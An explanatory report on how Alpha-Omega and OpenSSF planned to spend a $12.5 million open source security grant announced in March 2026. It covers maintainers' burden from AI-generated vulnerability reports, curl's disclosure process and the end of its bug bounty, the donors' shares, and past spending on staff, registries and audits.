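# How Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF planned to spend the $12.5 million open source security grant of March 2026

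## The grant, its two managers and the reports that prompted it

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), the non-profit organisation behind Linux and many other open source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two security initiatives within the foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money. Its stated purpose is to help people who maintain open source software deal with a surge of security findings, many from automated systems, and to make new security tools practical for them to use. AWS put $2.5 million into Alpha-Omega, but the announcement does not list the other donors' shares.

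Anyone may read, use and change the source code of open source software. Most commercial software contains open source components, and Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* puts the share of applications that do at up to 98%. A flaw in one widely used component can therefore expose many products.

### Who maintains open source software

That person is usually a maintainer, someone who decides what goes into an open source project and handles its bugs and releases. The website Open Source Security (2025) found that about 7 million of the 11.8 million open source projects in the ecosyste.ms catalogue have a single maintainer. The catalogue has no maintainer count for another 4 million, so roughly nine in ten of the projects with a count have only one.

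Popular projects look much the same, so obscure ones alone don't explain that figure. npm is the package registry from which developers download open source JavaScript components. Of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads a month, about half have one maintainer. Open Source Security found a similar pattern in the other ecosystems it checked, where an ecosystem is a registry, its projects and the institutions around them.

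Few of these people earn a living from the work. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business customers, surveyed them in 2024. Help Net Security reported that 60% described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, while 24% maintained open source as an explicit part of a salaried job. Only 3% had received income from an open source foundation. Respondents spent 11% of their maintenance time on security, up from 4% in 2021.

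### The path of a report

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do harm. Someone who finds one normally tells the project in private, and the project publishes the flaw only when a fix is ready. This practice is known as coordinated disclosure. The details vary, but curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, documents its own procedure unusually well. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and leads its development, estimates that it runs in up to 30 billion installations. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described the steps as they stood that September:

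1. The reporter submits a description of the suspected flaw through HackerOne, a platform for security reports. Only the reporter and curl's security team, seven experienced maintainers at the time, can see it.
2. The team does the triage: it decides whether the report is valid, new, in scope and urgent before anyone works on a fix. This takes from a few hours to several days and usually occupies more than one person. The team dismisses most reports here and moves ordinary bugs to the public tracker.
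3. For the small fraction left, the team and the reporter work out what triggers the flaw and what it could lead to. They agree on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and draft a first patch.
4. Maintainers put the fix into the public code, where it can undergo tests and review. They do this early for low and medium flaws, without mentioning security. For graver ones they wait until about 48 hours before the release, which leaves attackers little time to study the change.
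5. The team writes a security advisory, a notice describing the vulnerability and its fix, and involves the reporter to get the details right.
6. The team assigns a CVE, an entry with a unique number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. curl has the authority to issue its own numbers.
7. About a week before the release, the team warns the makers of open source operating systems, so that they can prepare updates.
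8. On release day the maintainers publish the new version, the advisory and the CVE, and open the original report to the public.

After that, everyone who uses the software has to install the new version. The reporter finds the flaw and answers questions about it. Maintainers do nearly everything else, including the triage, even when a report leads to no CVE.

curl has since given up part of this procedure under the weight of reports. From 26 October 2026, as Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explained, the project wants every low or medium report as a public issue on GitHub and keeps only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high, so coordinated disclosure is now the exception at curl. Stenberg does not expect public handling to reduce the work per report. He hopes that more people will share it, and he accepts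 that attackers get a slightly longer window in exchange.

### Why reports became cheap and checks stayed costly

The effort of finding a flaw used to limit the number of reports. It took specialised tools and skill, and AWS says the process from search to repair often took many months. Anyone who went to that trouble had usually found a real flaw. Now, as Stenberg explained at FOSDEM, an open source conference in Brussels, a person can ask a language model for a security problem, ask it to make the problem sound horrible, and send off the result (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). Users of OpenClaw, an open source AI agent, can also set up software that searches projects for bugs and files the reports by itself, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*.

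A maintainer who receives a report still has to find out whether the flaw exists. In May 2025 curl received a report of a "novel exploit" in its handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included a demonstration, a description of the test setup and output from a debugger, but the debugger session was invented and the function at the centre of the report did not exist in curl. Stenberg told his audience that he had wasted far too much time on it. Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for low-quality reports or code that someone produced with AI and submitted without proper checking.

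Deciding whether a real defect in the code matters is harder, and depends on the project's threat model, which states which attacks the software must withstand and which are outside its responsibility. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports Kubernetes and other infrastructure software, gives the example of a program that already requires root access, meaning full control of the machine. If such a program lets its user take privileged actions, that is not a vulnerability, because the user could take them anyway. A report about it would be a false positive, even if its technical description were entirely correct.

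Many projects have never published a threat model, so reporters and their AI tools have none to check findings against. Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, complained about this on an OpenSSF podcast and described an experienced researcher who had filtered his AI findings before submitting them to a project. The project agreed that the flaws were real, but none gave an attacker any useful new privilege. It did not want to discard the reports, so even this careful researcher had added to its work.

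Maintainers used to shorten this work by talking with the reporter. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, told Axios that many people who now submit reports lack the knowledge to answer a maintainer's follow-up questions. The demonstrations attached to reports can also mislead. CNCF has seen exploits that attack a copy of some of the project's code instead of the actual application. Such exploits are easier for models to write but prove little about the application itself.

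Maintainers also cannot stop reading the reports, because some are right. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that a real vulnerability endangers users however someone found it. If maintainers refuse to issue a CVE, another body can still assign one through the CVE programme's appeals process.

### How much work the reports make

In the same Axios article, published on 10 March 2026, a week before the grant, Robinson estimated that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week and less popular ones got one a month. He said some projects now received hundreds at once, and each report could take a maintainer two to eight unplanned hours.

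At that rate, one hundred reports take 200 to 800 hours, or 5 to 20 forty-hour weeks for one person. The earlier flow of two or three reports a week took 4 to 24 hours a week. Hardly any maintainer has forty hours a week for triage. Someone who works full time on a project and spends 11% of that time on security, the share in Tidelift's survey, has 4.4 hours a week and would need about 45 to 180 weeks to triage the hundred reports.

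These numbers are Robinson's rough estimates, and his organisation was about to receive money to deal with the problem. He said on the OpenSSF podcast that the two-to-eight-hour range came from developers he had talked to and applied to a rigorous check. A team that recognises a report as a duplicate or an obvious fabrication can close it much sooner. The range covers only the work of confirming or refuting a report, so the fix, the advisory and the release take additional time.

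Others who handle reports give similar or higher figures. CNCF and Stenberg (2026), in the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, both estimate hours to days per report, and Stenberg adds that better reports take longer to process. curl received about ten new reports a day for several days that month, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At Robinson's rate, checking them would take 20 to 80 hours a day, compared with the 56 hours available to seven people working eight-hour days on nothing else.

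### The end of curl's bug bounty

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that curl opened its first real one with HackerOne in April 2019. Rewards ran from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The bounty was meant to pay people for slow, skilled work that they would not otherwise do. Once AI let people produce plausible reports with almost no effort, they could submit them on the chance of a reward, and Stenberg believes that the money drew many of the poor reports.

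In the talk that Brockmeier covered, he estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability. By early 2026, the share was one in 20 or 30. If every report took Robinson's two to eight hours, the triage time per real vulnerability would have risen from 12–48 hours to 40–240. The true increase was probably smaller, because the worst reports are quick to dismiss.

Stenberg tried milder remedies first. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed them publicly, which worked a little. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, and curl moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time.

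Because curl had both stopped paying rewards and moved its reporting to GitHub, the outcome is hard to interpret. The number of reports had dropped substantially by late February, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, could not say which change was responsible. GitHub's reporting system also lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports and a way to comment privately among themselves. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Reports then came in at about twice the 2025 rate, so ending the payments had reduced their number for a few weeks at most, but Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, found that most of them were now good.

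### Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF

OpenSSF is the older of the grant's two managers. According to the Linux Foundation's *Technology and Enterprise Leaders Combine Efforts to Improve Open Source Security* (2020), it began on 3 August 2020 by combining existing efforts, including the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the foundation had set up after the Heartbleed bug of 2014, and a coalition that GitHub had started in 2019. Its first governing board included GitHub, Google, IBM, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. According to OpenSSF (2026), it had 117 member organisations in 2025. Its working groups develop security practices and tools, and it offers free courses.

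Alpha-Omega mainly gives out money. Winser said on the OpenSSF podcast that the project dates back to OpenSSF's founding, when Microsoft and Google each put money into a Linux Foundation account before anyone had decided how to spend it. The plan later came from a paper by Michael Scovetta, and OpenSSF (2022) announced the project on 1 February 2022 with $5 million from the two companies. The announcement followed a meeting at the White House, and companies had recently rushed to update their software because of a flaw in Log4j, a very widely used library.

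The name Alpha-Omega stood for two methods. "Alpha" meant expert help for the most critical projects, including security audits, which are time-limited reviews of a project's code and practices. "Omega" meant automated analysis of at least 10,000 other widely used projects, with analysts sorting the findings before maintainers received them. Alpha-Omega now has an annual budget of more than $7 million. Its eight backers are the seven donors of the March 2026 grant and the bank Citi. It has no full-time staff, and Winser works part time.

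The relationship between Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF is less clear than their joint announcement suggests. The *Reports* page on Alpha-Omega's site describes Alpha-Omega as "an OpenSSF project" in the summary for 2022, but as working "in partnership with OpenSSF" in the summary for 2023. By then it was a "Directed Fund" with Google, AWS and Microsoft as continuing stakeholders. OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024) gave quick decisions and easier fundraising as the reasons for this structure. OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega* page now lists it as an "associated project", but AWS still described it as part of OpenSSF when the grant was announced.

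In its post about the grant, OpenSSF listed $5.8 million of Alpha-Omega's spending among the results of OpenSSF's collective work in 2025, so adding the two organizations' figures together can count the same dollars twice. OpenSSF said its task under the new grant was to help with triage. Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* set three objectives for the money: to repair exploitable flaws faster with AI, to give at least 10,000 projects early access to advanced AI security tools, and to enable 100,000 maintainers to use such tools.

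## What the March 2026 announcements promised

The Linux Foundation, its two initiatives and several donors each published an account of the grant on 17 March 2026. Alpha-Omega gave the most detail. It said how it would pursue each of its three objectives and how people should judge the outcome, but it gave numbers for only two of the objectives.

### Alpha-Omega's three objectives

The first objective was to help critical open source projects and ecosystems find exploitable flaws with AI and fix them quickly, especially flaws that could harm many products built on the same code. Alpha-Omega planned to work directly with foundations and maintainers and to fit the tools into each project's existing workflow. The tools had to be effective and comfortable to use, produce few false positives and little AI slop, and add little work for maintainers. Alpha-Omega set no target number of projects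 or fixes for this objective.

The second objective was to help at least 10,000 critical projects use advanced AI security tools before attackers widely had the same capabilities. Alpha-Omega wanted to build trusted ways to access the tools, work closely with maintainers and their communities, and create arrangements that could grow beyond one-off engagements. The timing matters because attackers can also use AI models to find flaws, and maintainers who scan and repair their code first leave fewer for them to find.

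How long that head start lasts depends largely on the companies that build the models, because they decide who may use a new model and when to release it to everyone else. Three of them (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) are among the donors. AWS, however, said on the same day that attackers already have equal access to powerful models. Both accounts can be true if Alpha-Omega meant models that were not yet public. Three weeks later, Anthropic introduced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave the model to selected organisations to search for flaws and did not plan to make it generally available.

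OpenSSF also gave the figure of ten thousand for Alpha-Omega's original "Omega" method. Under that method, analysts were to sort the findings first. Under the 2026 plan, the projects apply the tools themselves, which leaves maintainers with more of the work of judging the findings unless the tools do it well.

Alpha-Omega did not explain which projects count as critical. About 13,000 npm packages have more than a million downloads a month, so npm alone could fill the list of 10,000 and still leave some out. In the Linux Foundation's press release, Winser spoke of bringing AI security help to "hundreds of thousands of projects", of which 10,000 would be at most 5%.

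The third objective was for at least 100,000 maintainers to know about AI tools that find and fix serious vulnerabilities, and to be able to adopt them effectively. Alpha-Omega planned workshops, conference talks, community work and free guidance on where AI improves security work without adding an undue burden. The target is ambitious but not absurd, since more than 280,000 maintainers on GitHub qualify for its free tools, according to the company's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. Deciding what to count is harder, because a half-hour conference talk can make someone aware of a tool, but using it well on a real project takes practice. Attendance figures would therefore cover only awareness, the easier part of the objective.

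Alpha-Omega also said it would judge the whole effort by whether maintainers could use AI to reduce risk, fix serious vulnerabilities faster and strengthen the software supply chain (the components that go into other software) over the long term. It would not judge success by how much AI it brought into open source. OpenSSF adopted the same test in nearly the same words.

The test is sensible, but neither body said how it would apply it. Measuring "faster" requires a starting figure, such as the usual time between a report and a fix in the projects concerned, and they gave none. The two numerical targets count only how many projects and people the programme reaches, so Alpha-Omega could reach 10,000 projects without shortening the time to a fix in any of them. Work that greatly helped 200 heavily used projects would still fall far short of the target.

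### Sorting reports and searching code

The donors had their own emphases. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026), in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, wrote for Google that the money should take security beyond the discovery of vulnerabilities to the deployment of fixes. GitHub likewise put help with triage and repair ahead of a larger number of findings. The main differences between the statements are these:

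| Statement by | Role of the two bodies | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | Both manage the money | Making new security tools practical for maintainers who face a surge of findings |
| Alpha-Omega | Both manage the money | Finding and fixing flaws with AI, early access, training |
| OpenSSF | Both manage the money | Triage and processing of AI-generated reports |
| AWS | Both receive money | Confirming and fixing real flaws, filtering out poor reports |
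| Kotsovinos and Flynn | Both manage the money | Turning a flood of findings into deployed fixes |
| GitHub | The money supports Alpha-Omega | Bringing AI security tools into existing workflows |

OpenSSF's post suggests that maintainers would get help with the reports they had already received, while Alpha-Omega's suggests that they would get a tool that looks for flaws in their projects' code. Alpha-Omega mentioned slop and false positives only as faults that its tools should avoid. None of its three objectives is to reduce the number of reports that strangers send.

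Filtering starts with a report and has to establish whether the code it describes exists, whether the demonstration works against the real application, whether someone has already reported the flaw, and whether the project's threat model covers it. If the filter works, maintainers read fewer reports. The worst error is discarding a report of a real vulnerability, because the maintainers never learn of it and users stay exposed.

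A search tool examines code and produces findings that nobody has reported yet. If it works, maintainers have more to do at first, because each real vulnerability needs a fix and usually an advisory and a release. Checking a false positive takes them as long as checking a stranger's bad report.

AWS pointed to Anthropic's report that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found and confirmed over 500 high-severity flaws in a first round of work on open source code. At Robinson's two to eight hours per report, maintainers would need 1,000 to 4,000 hours to confirm 500 findings, before anyone wrote a patch. Findings that have already been validated are probably quicker to confirm than the average report, but someone still has to fix the flaws.

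Repairs have fallen behind discoveries, according to Varun Badhwar, chief executive of the security company Endor Labs. In a June press release from the Linux Foundation (2026), he said that fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated open source vulnerabilities found in recent months had a patch. He gave no source for the figure and was promoting Akrites, a new joint effort to repair such flaws.

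Projects still have a good reason to search for flaws first. Outsiders can use many of the same models as maintainers, so a project that has already run them will recognise some incoming reports as duplicates. Once it has fixed a flaw, nobody can validly report it against the current version. But searching doesn't help with invented reports, like the one curl received about HTTP/3, so a project overwhelmed by those needs the filter.

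Both jobs benefit from a written threat model and an automatic way to reproduce a flaw, so one tool might serve for both. Neither Alpha-Omega nor OpenSSF named such a tool in March. Their posts suggest that OpenSSF would handle triage and Alpha-Omega would handle search and access, but neither announced that division. However, AWS expected Alpha-Omega's tools to help projects keep pace with incoming reports too.

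### The donors' shares

The Linux Foundation listed seven donors from five corporate groups, since GitHub is part of Microsoft and Google DeepMind is part of Google. Kotsovinos and Flynn grouped them this way. AWS said its share was $2.5 million, and five shares of that size would total $12.5 million.

A second figure is consistent with equal shares of $2.5 million. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had donated that amount to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation. Zemlin (2026), the foundation's chief executive, repeated the figure in *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Neither connected it with the grant of three weeks earlier, so it could in principle be a separate donation. If it was the same money, the other three groups gave $7.5 million between them. Equal shares of this size also have a precedent, since Microsoft and Google each put $2.5 million into Alpha-Omega in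 2023, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members*.

Equal shares are therefore likely, but they remain an inference. Google, Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI gave no figures for themselves in their March statements.

On the same day, GitHub announced another $5.5 million, separate from the grant, in funding and credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This money goes to GitHub's own Secure Open Source Fund, which trains maintainers in security and pays their projects to take part. GitHub reported that the fund had supported 138 projects with more than 200 maintainers, and that 191 new CVEs had followed. GitHub also promised to improve its private reporting system so that poor reports take less of maintainers' time, and presented this further filtering work as part of its own Security Lab's work.

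### What the announcements left out

None of the March statements breaks down the $12.5 million by purpose. Most of it could go to engineers, software, computing or workshops. It is unclear from the three objectives which one Alpha-Omega expected to cost the most, or whether it had decided.

The announcements also omit how Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would split the money. AWS wrote that both would receive funding, but described its $2.5 million as an investment in Alpha-Omega. GitHub described the entire $12.5 million as support for Alpha-Omega. Anthropic named both bodies as recipients of its donation. OpenSSF promised resources and dedicated projects for overworked maintainers without saying how much money it would have for them.

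No one gave a deadline either. The closest thing is the second objective's condition that projects should have the tools before attackers widely do, which nobody can date in advance. Alpha-Omega's annual budget is more than $7 million. At $7 million a year, the $12.5 million would last about 21 months if it paid for everything Alpha-Omega does, which it may not. AWS called its contribution "additional", and Alpha-Omega did not explain whether the grant would add to its usual budget or supply part of it.

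Alpha-Omega later published rules for choosing projects, although they apply to its grants in general. It replaced its rolling review with four application cycles a year and published a calendar for 2026–2027. Applicants submit a short form in the first month of a cycle. In the second month, Alpha-Omega's team works out a detailed proposal with those whose projects fit its aims. In the third, it decides which projects to fund and pays out the money.

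Single projects, foundations and shared services such as registries may apply if the software has a recognised open source licence. Alpha-Omega weighs the likely effect on security and how well the applicant and Alpha-Omega's team agree during the second month. It still has not published a definition of "critical". According to Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply*, applicants should assume that reviewers know very little about their project and should make the case that it is critical infrastructure.

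These rules cover when and how a maintainer can ask for money, but not how much of the March grant is available in each cycle or how Alpha-Omega will find its 10,000 projects. The process is also poorly suited to that many projects. To bring them all in within a year, the team would have to work out 2,500 proposals per quarter, and Alpha-Omega's home page lists nine people. Each recipient must publish monthly reports, attend monthly meetings and contribute blog posts at the beginning, middle and end of the funding. That is reasonable for a grant of several hundred thousand dollars, but a small project might spend more time on the reports than the grant would pay for.

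The home page also shows that five of the seven people on the leadership team work for Google, Microsoft or AWS, so the donors' employees help to run the fund. They have experience securing open source software at a very large scale, but their employers also sell AI tools of the kind that Alpha-Omega wants maintainers to adopt.

On 25 June 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that Alpha-Omega would provide seed funding for Akrites. Akrites has a shared team that handles vulnerability reports for widely used projects, so that maintainers hear from one partner instead of receiving duplicates and conflicting patches from many companies. OpenSSF and AWS had described similar help with incoming reports in March. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will fix the latest version itself. The foundation did not say how much Alpha-Omega would provide or whether the money came from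 the March grant.

### What $12.5 million buys for 10,000 projects

Split equally, the $12.5 million would come to $1,250 for each of 10,000 projects, or $125 for each of 100,000 maintainers. The actual averages would be lower, because the grant has to cover both targets as well as the first objective and administration.

If a maintainer charged $50 an hour, $1,250 would pay for 25 hours, enough to check 3 to 12 reports at Robinson's rate. curl received about ten reports a day for several days in October 2026.

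Programmes that work with projects individually spend much more on each one. GitHub offered every project in the April 2026 session of its Secure Open Source Fund $10,000, three weeks of security training, a subscription to its Copilot coding assistant and $100,000 in Azure credits. Giving 10,000 projects the cash alone would cost $100 million, eight times the March grant. Alpha-Omega's security audits cost an average of about $20,000 each in 2025, so the whole grant would pay for roughly 600.

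To reach 10,000 projects, Alpha-Omega therefore has to pay for things that many projects share, rather than fund each project separately. Its post suggests this approach by referring to foundations and to mechanisms that scale. A foundation that looks after a whole ecosystem can employ one security engineer for many projects, and Alpha-Omega spent more than $3.5 million on such engineers in 2025. Similarly, once someone has built a tool that checks whether a reported exploit works, another project can use it for little more than the cost of computing and setup.

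Setting up the tools may be the expensive part. Alpha-Omega promised to fit them into each project's workflow, which takes someone who knows the project. Even one day of an engineer's time for each of the 10,000 projects would add up to about 45 years of work for one person, at 220 working days a year. It seems more likely that a few ecosystems will get close attention and most projects will get a standard tool with instructions.

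Running the models also costs money. Once the free credits had run out, Anthropic's price for Claude Mythos Preview was $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million tokens it writes. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A model that searches for flaws both reads and writes, and it may go over the same code many times.

For this reason, donated use of models could matter more to the second objective than the cash. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, again eight times the March grant, to its Project Glasswing partners and the other organisations it admitted. Much of that goes to large companies, which also use it to scan their own products. In August 2026 Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open source (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*), which also consists of usage credits (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands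 Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). Neither sum is part of the March grant.

Zemlin argued that maintainers must get such tools for free because any price would keep many of them from adopting the tools. He is surely right about unpaid volunteers. But a dollar of credit is worth a dollar only to someone who would otherwise have spent it on model use, and it usually costs the company granting it less than a dollar. Credits also pay only for the model's work. Maintainers still have to read the findings, decide which ones matter and take responsibility for the fixes, and most of them do this in their spare time.

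### The criticism of the donors

Some press coverage held the donors partly responsible for the problem the grant was meant to address. The full headline of It's FOSS's *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security to Fix a Problem* adds that the companies' own tools helped create the problem. In the article, Sourav Rudra called the grant a step in the right direction but wrote that "deep-pocketed AI giants need to do better". The German news site heise online observed in *AI Slop vs. Open Source* that all the donors offer AI tools and are therefore "not entirely innocent". The site was concerned about more than security reports, since people without technical training now use AI to submit code changes that maintainers have to review.

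Others objected that the sum was too small. The Stack ran the headline *7 tech companies worth trillions pledge $12.5m to open source security* above a picture of Ebenezer Scrooge.

The donors did not really dispute the first charge, that AI models contributed to the problem. Stormy Peters, who leads open source strategy at AWS, said in the Linux Foundation's press release that the advanced models creating the new problems can also solve them, through better tools and automation, if companies and the open source community work together. AWS added in its own post that AI-generated reports can be invaluable as well as troublesome, and that the burden should not fall entirely on overwhelmed maintainers. AWS and its critics agree on that last point, at least in principle.

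Critics can still question whether the remedy works and whether it is large enough. The March statements offered better evidence for finding flaws than for repairing them. Zemlin reported in April that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel, had started out sceptical but now considered some AI-generated patches "pretty good". The remark is second-hand, covers only some patches, and was passed on by the head of the organisation that received the money. It still carries some weight because Kroah-Hartman had warned in the grant's press release that money alone would not solve the problem.

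AWS's argument does not resolve concerns about the size of the grant. Even if models can eventually do most of the triage and repair, someone has to pay in the meantime for the engineers who adapt the tools and the maintainers who check the results. The donors also have a commercial interest in this remedy. AWS described its own AI development and security products in its post, and GitHub presented Copilot as a way for maintainers to find and fix risks. A project that builds its security work around a donated model may have to pay for it or change tools when the credits run out.

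## How the two bodies had spent money before, and how they award it

By the time of the March 2026 grant, Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation. That is an average of about $285,000 each, although Winser said on the OpenSSF podcast that the project counts such totals in "big chunky ways". By OpenSSF's count, Alpha-Omega gave out nearly $6 million in 2024 and more than $7 million in 2025. The $12.5 million March grant is more than half of what Alpha-Omega had given out in the previous four years.

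### Where the money went in 2025

Alpha-Omega published a rough breakdown of its 2025 spending when it announced the new grant:

| Purpose | Amount | Share of $7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineers at major open source foundations | over $3.5 million | 50% |
| Package registries | $1.75 million | 25% |
| More than 60 security audits | $1.25 million | 18% |
| Everything else | about $0.5 million | 7% |

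The last row is simply what remains. Alpha-Omega mentioned dozens of meetings and workshops but put no price on them.

In practice, "long-term security work" has mostly meant paying salaries. In the summer of 2025, the engineers at the Python Software Foundation fixed flaws in Python itself, dealt with a surge of malware reports on PyPI and responded to a phishing attack, according to Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025). Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q2 2025* (2025) lists new rules for deleting packages and a plan for a single sign-on system among the spring's work at Ruby Central, which runs the registry for the Ruby language. This work maintains systems that many projects share, and little of it resembles the AI tools Alpha-Omega promised in March 2026.

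OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) puts Alpha-Omega's spending for the same year at "over $5.8 million" in 14 critical projects, roughly $1.2 million less than Alpha-Omega's own figure. Neither body has explained the difference. It may be due to timing, because OpenSSF released the report on 11 December, before the year was over, and noted in it that Alpha-Omega's complete report would follow in early 2026. OpenSSF may also have left out the audits, since $7 million minus $1.25 million is $5.75 million. OpenSSF repeated the lower figure on 17 March, the day Alpha-Omega published the higher one. Alpha-Omega's figure is probably the better guide, as it is more recent and comes from the body that paid out the money.

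### The four kinds of grant

Winser sorts Alpha-Omega's grants into four categories: staff, registries, audits and experiments. He explained them most fully in an interview with Open Source Security (2026).

A staff grant pays for someone whose whole job is the security of an ecosystem. Alpha-Omega first made these grants for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and then for Python, where it funds Seth Larson. Until then, Winser says, security in such a community had been "everybody's job or nobody's job". Alpha-Omega lists a $160,000 grant to the Python Software Foundation to continue Larson's role. The Security Engineer in Residence programme that began in May 2026 builds on this model.

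Alpha-Omega's donors decide each year whether to keep funding it, and Winser thinks that paying for an engineer for one year and then stopping would be worse than never starting. Alpha-Omega therefore keeps a year's money in reserve for its staff grants, so that it can give a foundation a full year's notice. Under this rule, a new post at $160,000 a year would need $320,000 up front, and the entire March grant would start about 39 such posts.

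Registry grants fund work on package registries, which Winser calls the app stores of software development, but with far weaker protections than a phone's app store. A change to a registry affects everyone who publishes or downloads packages through it, and an attacker who took over PyPI would have the same reach.

Most of Alpha-Omega's relationships begin with an audit. Winser uses audits to judge a team's character as well as its code. When applicants want money for a new security feature but insist that they don't need an audit, he takes that as a sign that they aren't ready. He learns most of what else he wants to know about a team from how it responds to the findings.

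Alpha-Omega spent $1.25 million on 60 audits in 2025, or about $20,000 each. Winser says that a full audit of an average project easily costs $100,000, so most of the 60 must have been smaller, or Alpha-Omega must have shared the cost, as it did for some work on Ruby.

Many were probably "rapid security reviews", which the Eclipse Foundation developed. The reviewer runs some automatic checks, asks the project to fill in a form, talks with its maintainers and then recommends the one change that would help most. Reviewer and project should each spend less than a couple of hours on it. In the audit programme that it started in the third quarter of 2025, Alpha-Omega covered seven projects in depth, including PyTorch and LLVM, and planned rapid reviews for over 20 more, among them NumPy, PostgreSQL and SQLite. The count of 60 therefore includes both expensive expert audits and reviews that take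 a few hours.

Rapid reviews may matter more for the new plan than the long format. Winser expects that software will soon do 90% of a rapid review within hours, and he agreed when his interviewer, Josh Bressers, suggested a price of about $5. Rapid reviews would then be one of the few existing Alpha-Omega activities that could reach 10,000 projects. At two hours per project, 10,000 reviews would still take 20,000 hours of maintainers' time.

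The fourth category, experiments, has a small budget if its money comes out of the remaining half a million. One project from 2025 traces which parts of a Java program call which others. With the help of AI, maintainers could then tell whether a known vulnerability in a component can affect their own code. Winser is relaxed about failed experiments, and recalls that David Nalley of AWS told the team it was not failing enough.

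In an earlier experiment relevant to the March plan, Alpha-Omega worked with vendors on tools that automatically found flaws, wrote fixes and submitted them. People then worked to get projects to accept the fixes. The team got far enough to estimate the cost of doing this in bulk. Winser compared the result to a boat that goes to the Pacific Garbage Patch and comes back full of plastic, leaving the patch as large as before. The tools have improved a great deal since, but better tools only partly solve the problem he described, because new flaws keep arriving unless projects change how they write and choose code. He also said he finds work at scale so hard because the pace of anything in open source depends on people.

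### Grants as a way to start something

When Alpha-Omega had its first $5 million, its founders asked how many engineers the money would pay for. They also considered whether the project should grow into a global fund that pays for all security work in open source. Winser told the OpenSSF podcast that they decided against it because even a billion dollars would not cover the work, and a fund of that size would need a large administration. He thinks what works well for a project without full-time staff would not survive such growth. Paying volunteers who maintain software at night and on weekends also can't get much more work done, because they have no more spare time.

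He prefers to use grants as a "catalyst". He argues that every project has settled into a balance of priorities, in which security usually ranks below new features and correct behaviour. A grant can get a community past the difficult first stage of changing that balance. If the new habits become normal, they continue after the money stops, and other communities can copy them. One of his examples is a set of automatic security tests. Someone has to pay for writing them, but afterwards every contributor's code has to pass them.

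The same idea changed how Alpha-Omega chooses projects. Winser no longer likes the phrase "critical open source project". Attempts to list such projects either included everything or reflected somebody's favourites, and the obvious candidates, such as Kubernetes, already had security teams. He now looks for places where a small intervention changes a whole ecosystem. That may be why the March plan left "critical" undefined.

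Writing about 2023, OpenSSF said that foundations had begun to follow Alpha-Omega's grants with security budgets and fundraising of their own. But three years later, Winser said that Alpha-Omega had hoped foundations would take over the salaries within two or three years, and that this had mostly not happened. He attributes this partly to the economy, and says some foundations have had more success than others. He encourages all of them to publish the share of their budget that goes to security, even if Alpha-Omega pays for it, so that their supporters come to expect such spending.

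Winser was blunter at FOSDEM in 2026, where he called the amount of registry work that depends on Alpha-Omega and Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund disturbing. He said of PyPI's security engineer, Mike Fiedler, that "Mike is screwed" if Alpha-Omega loses a single year's budget fight. In *Open Source Package Ecosystem*, his research page on registries, he attributes almost all security work at non-profit registries to those two funders and puts Alpha-Omega's part at about $4 million, which does not recur automatically. Tests and publishing rules could plausibly outlast a grant, but there is little evidence that salaries do, and salaries are half of the spending.

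### Why registries cost more as they grow

Winser contrasts registries with individual programs. If a developer spends a hundred hours writing a program, that is a hundred hours of work per user with one user, but almost none per user with a million, because copies are free. A registry keeps needing work as people use it. It has to store every new package, check it for malware, respond to publishers who have lost access to their accounts, and serve every download. Hardly anyone deletes old packages, so the collection keeps growing.

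The non-profit registries depend largely on donations to their foundations, and those donations do not rise with use. Winser estimated that all the registries together handle around 10 trillion downloads a year with 20 to 30 people, many of them volunteers. He counted seven people at one registry, which he hinted was Rust's, and said Alpha-Omega more or less paid two of them.

In his FOSDEM talk and both interviews, he overstated the point by saying that a registry's cost per use rises towards infinity. If each extra download costs the same small amount, the average cost per download falls towards that amount as fixed costs are spread over more users. The average rises only if each download or package needs more work than before. This may well be happening, since registries face more abuse and users expect more checks. But his argument holds even if it isn't, because a total cost that grows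 with use will eventually exceed a flat income.

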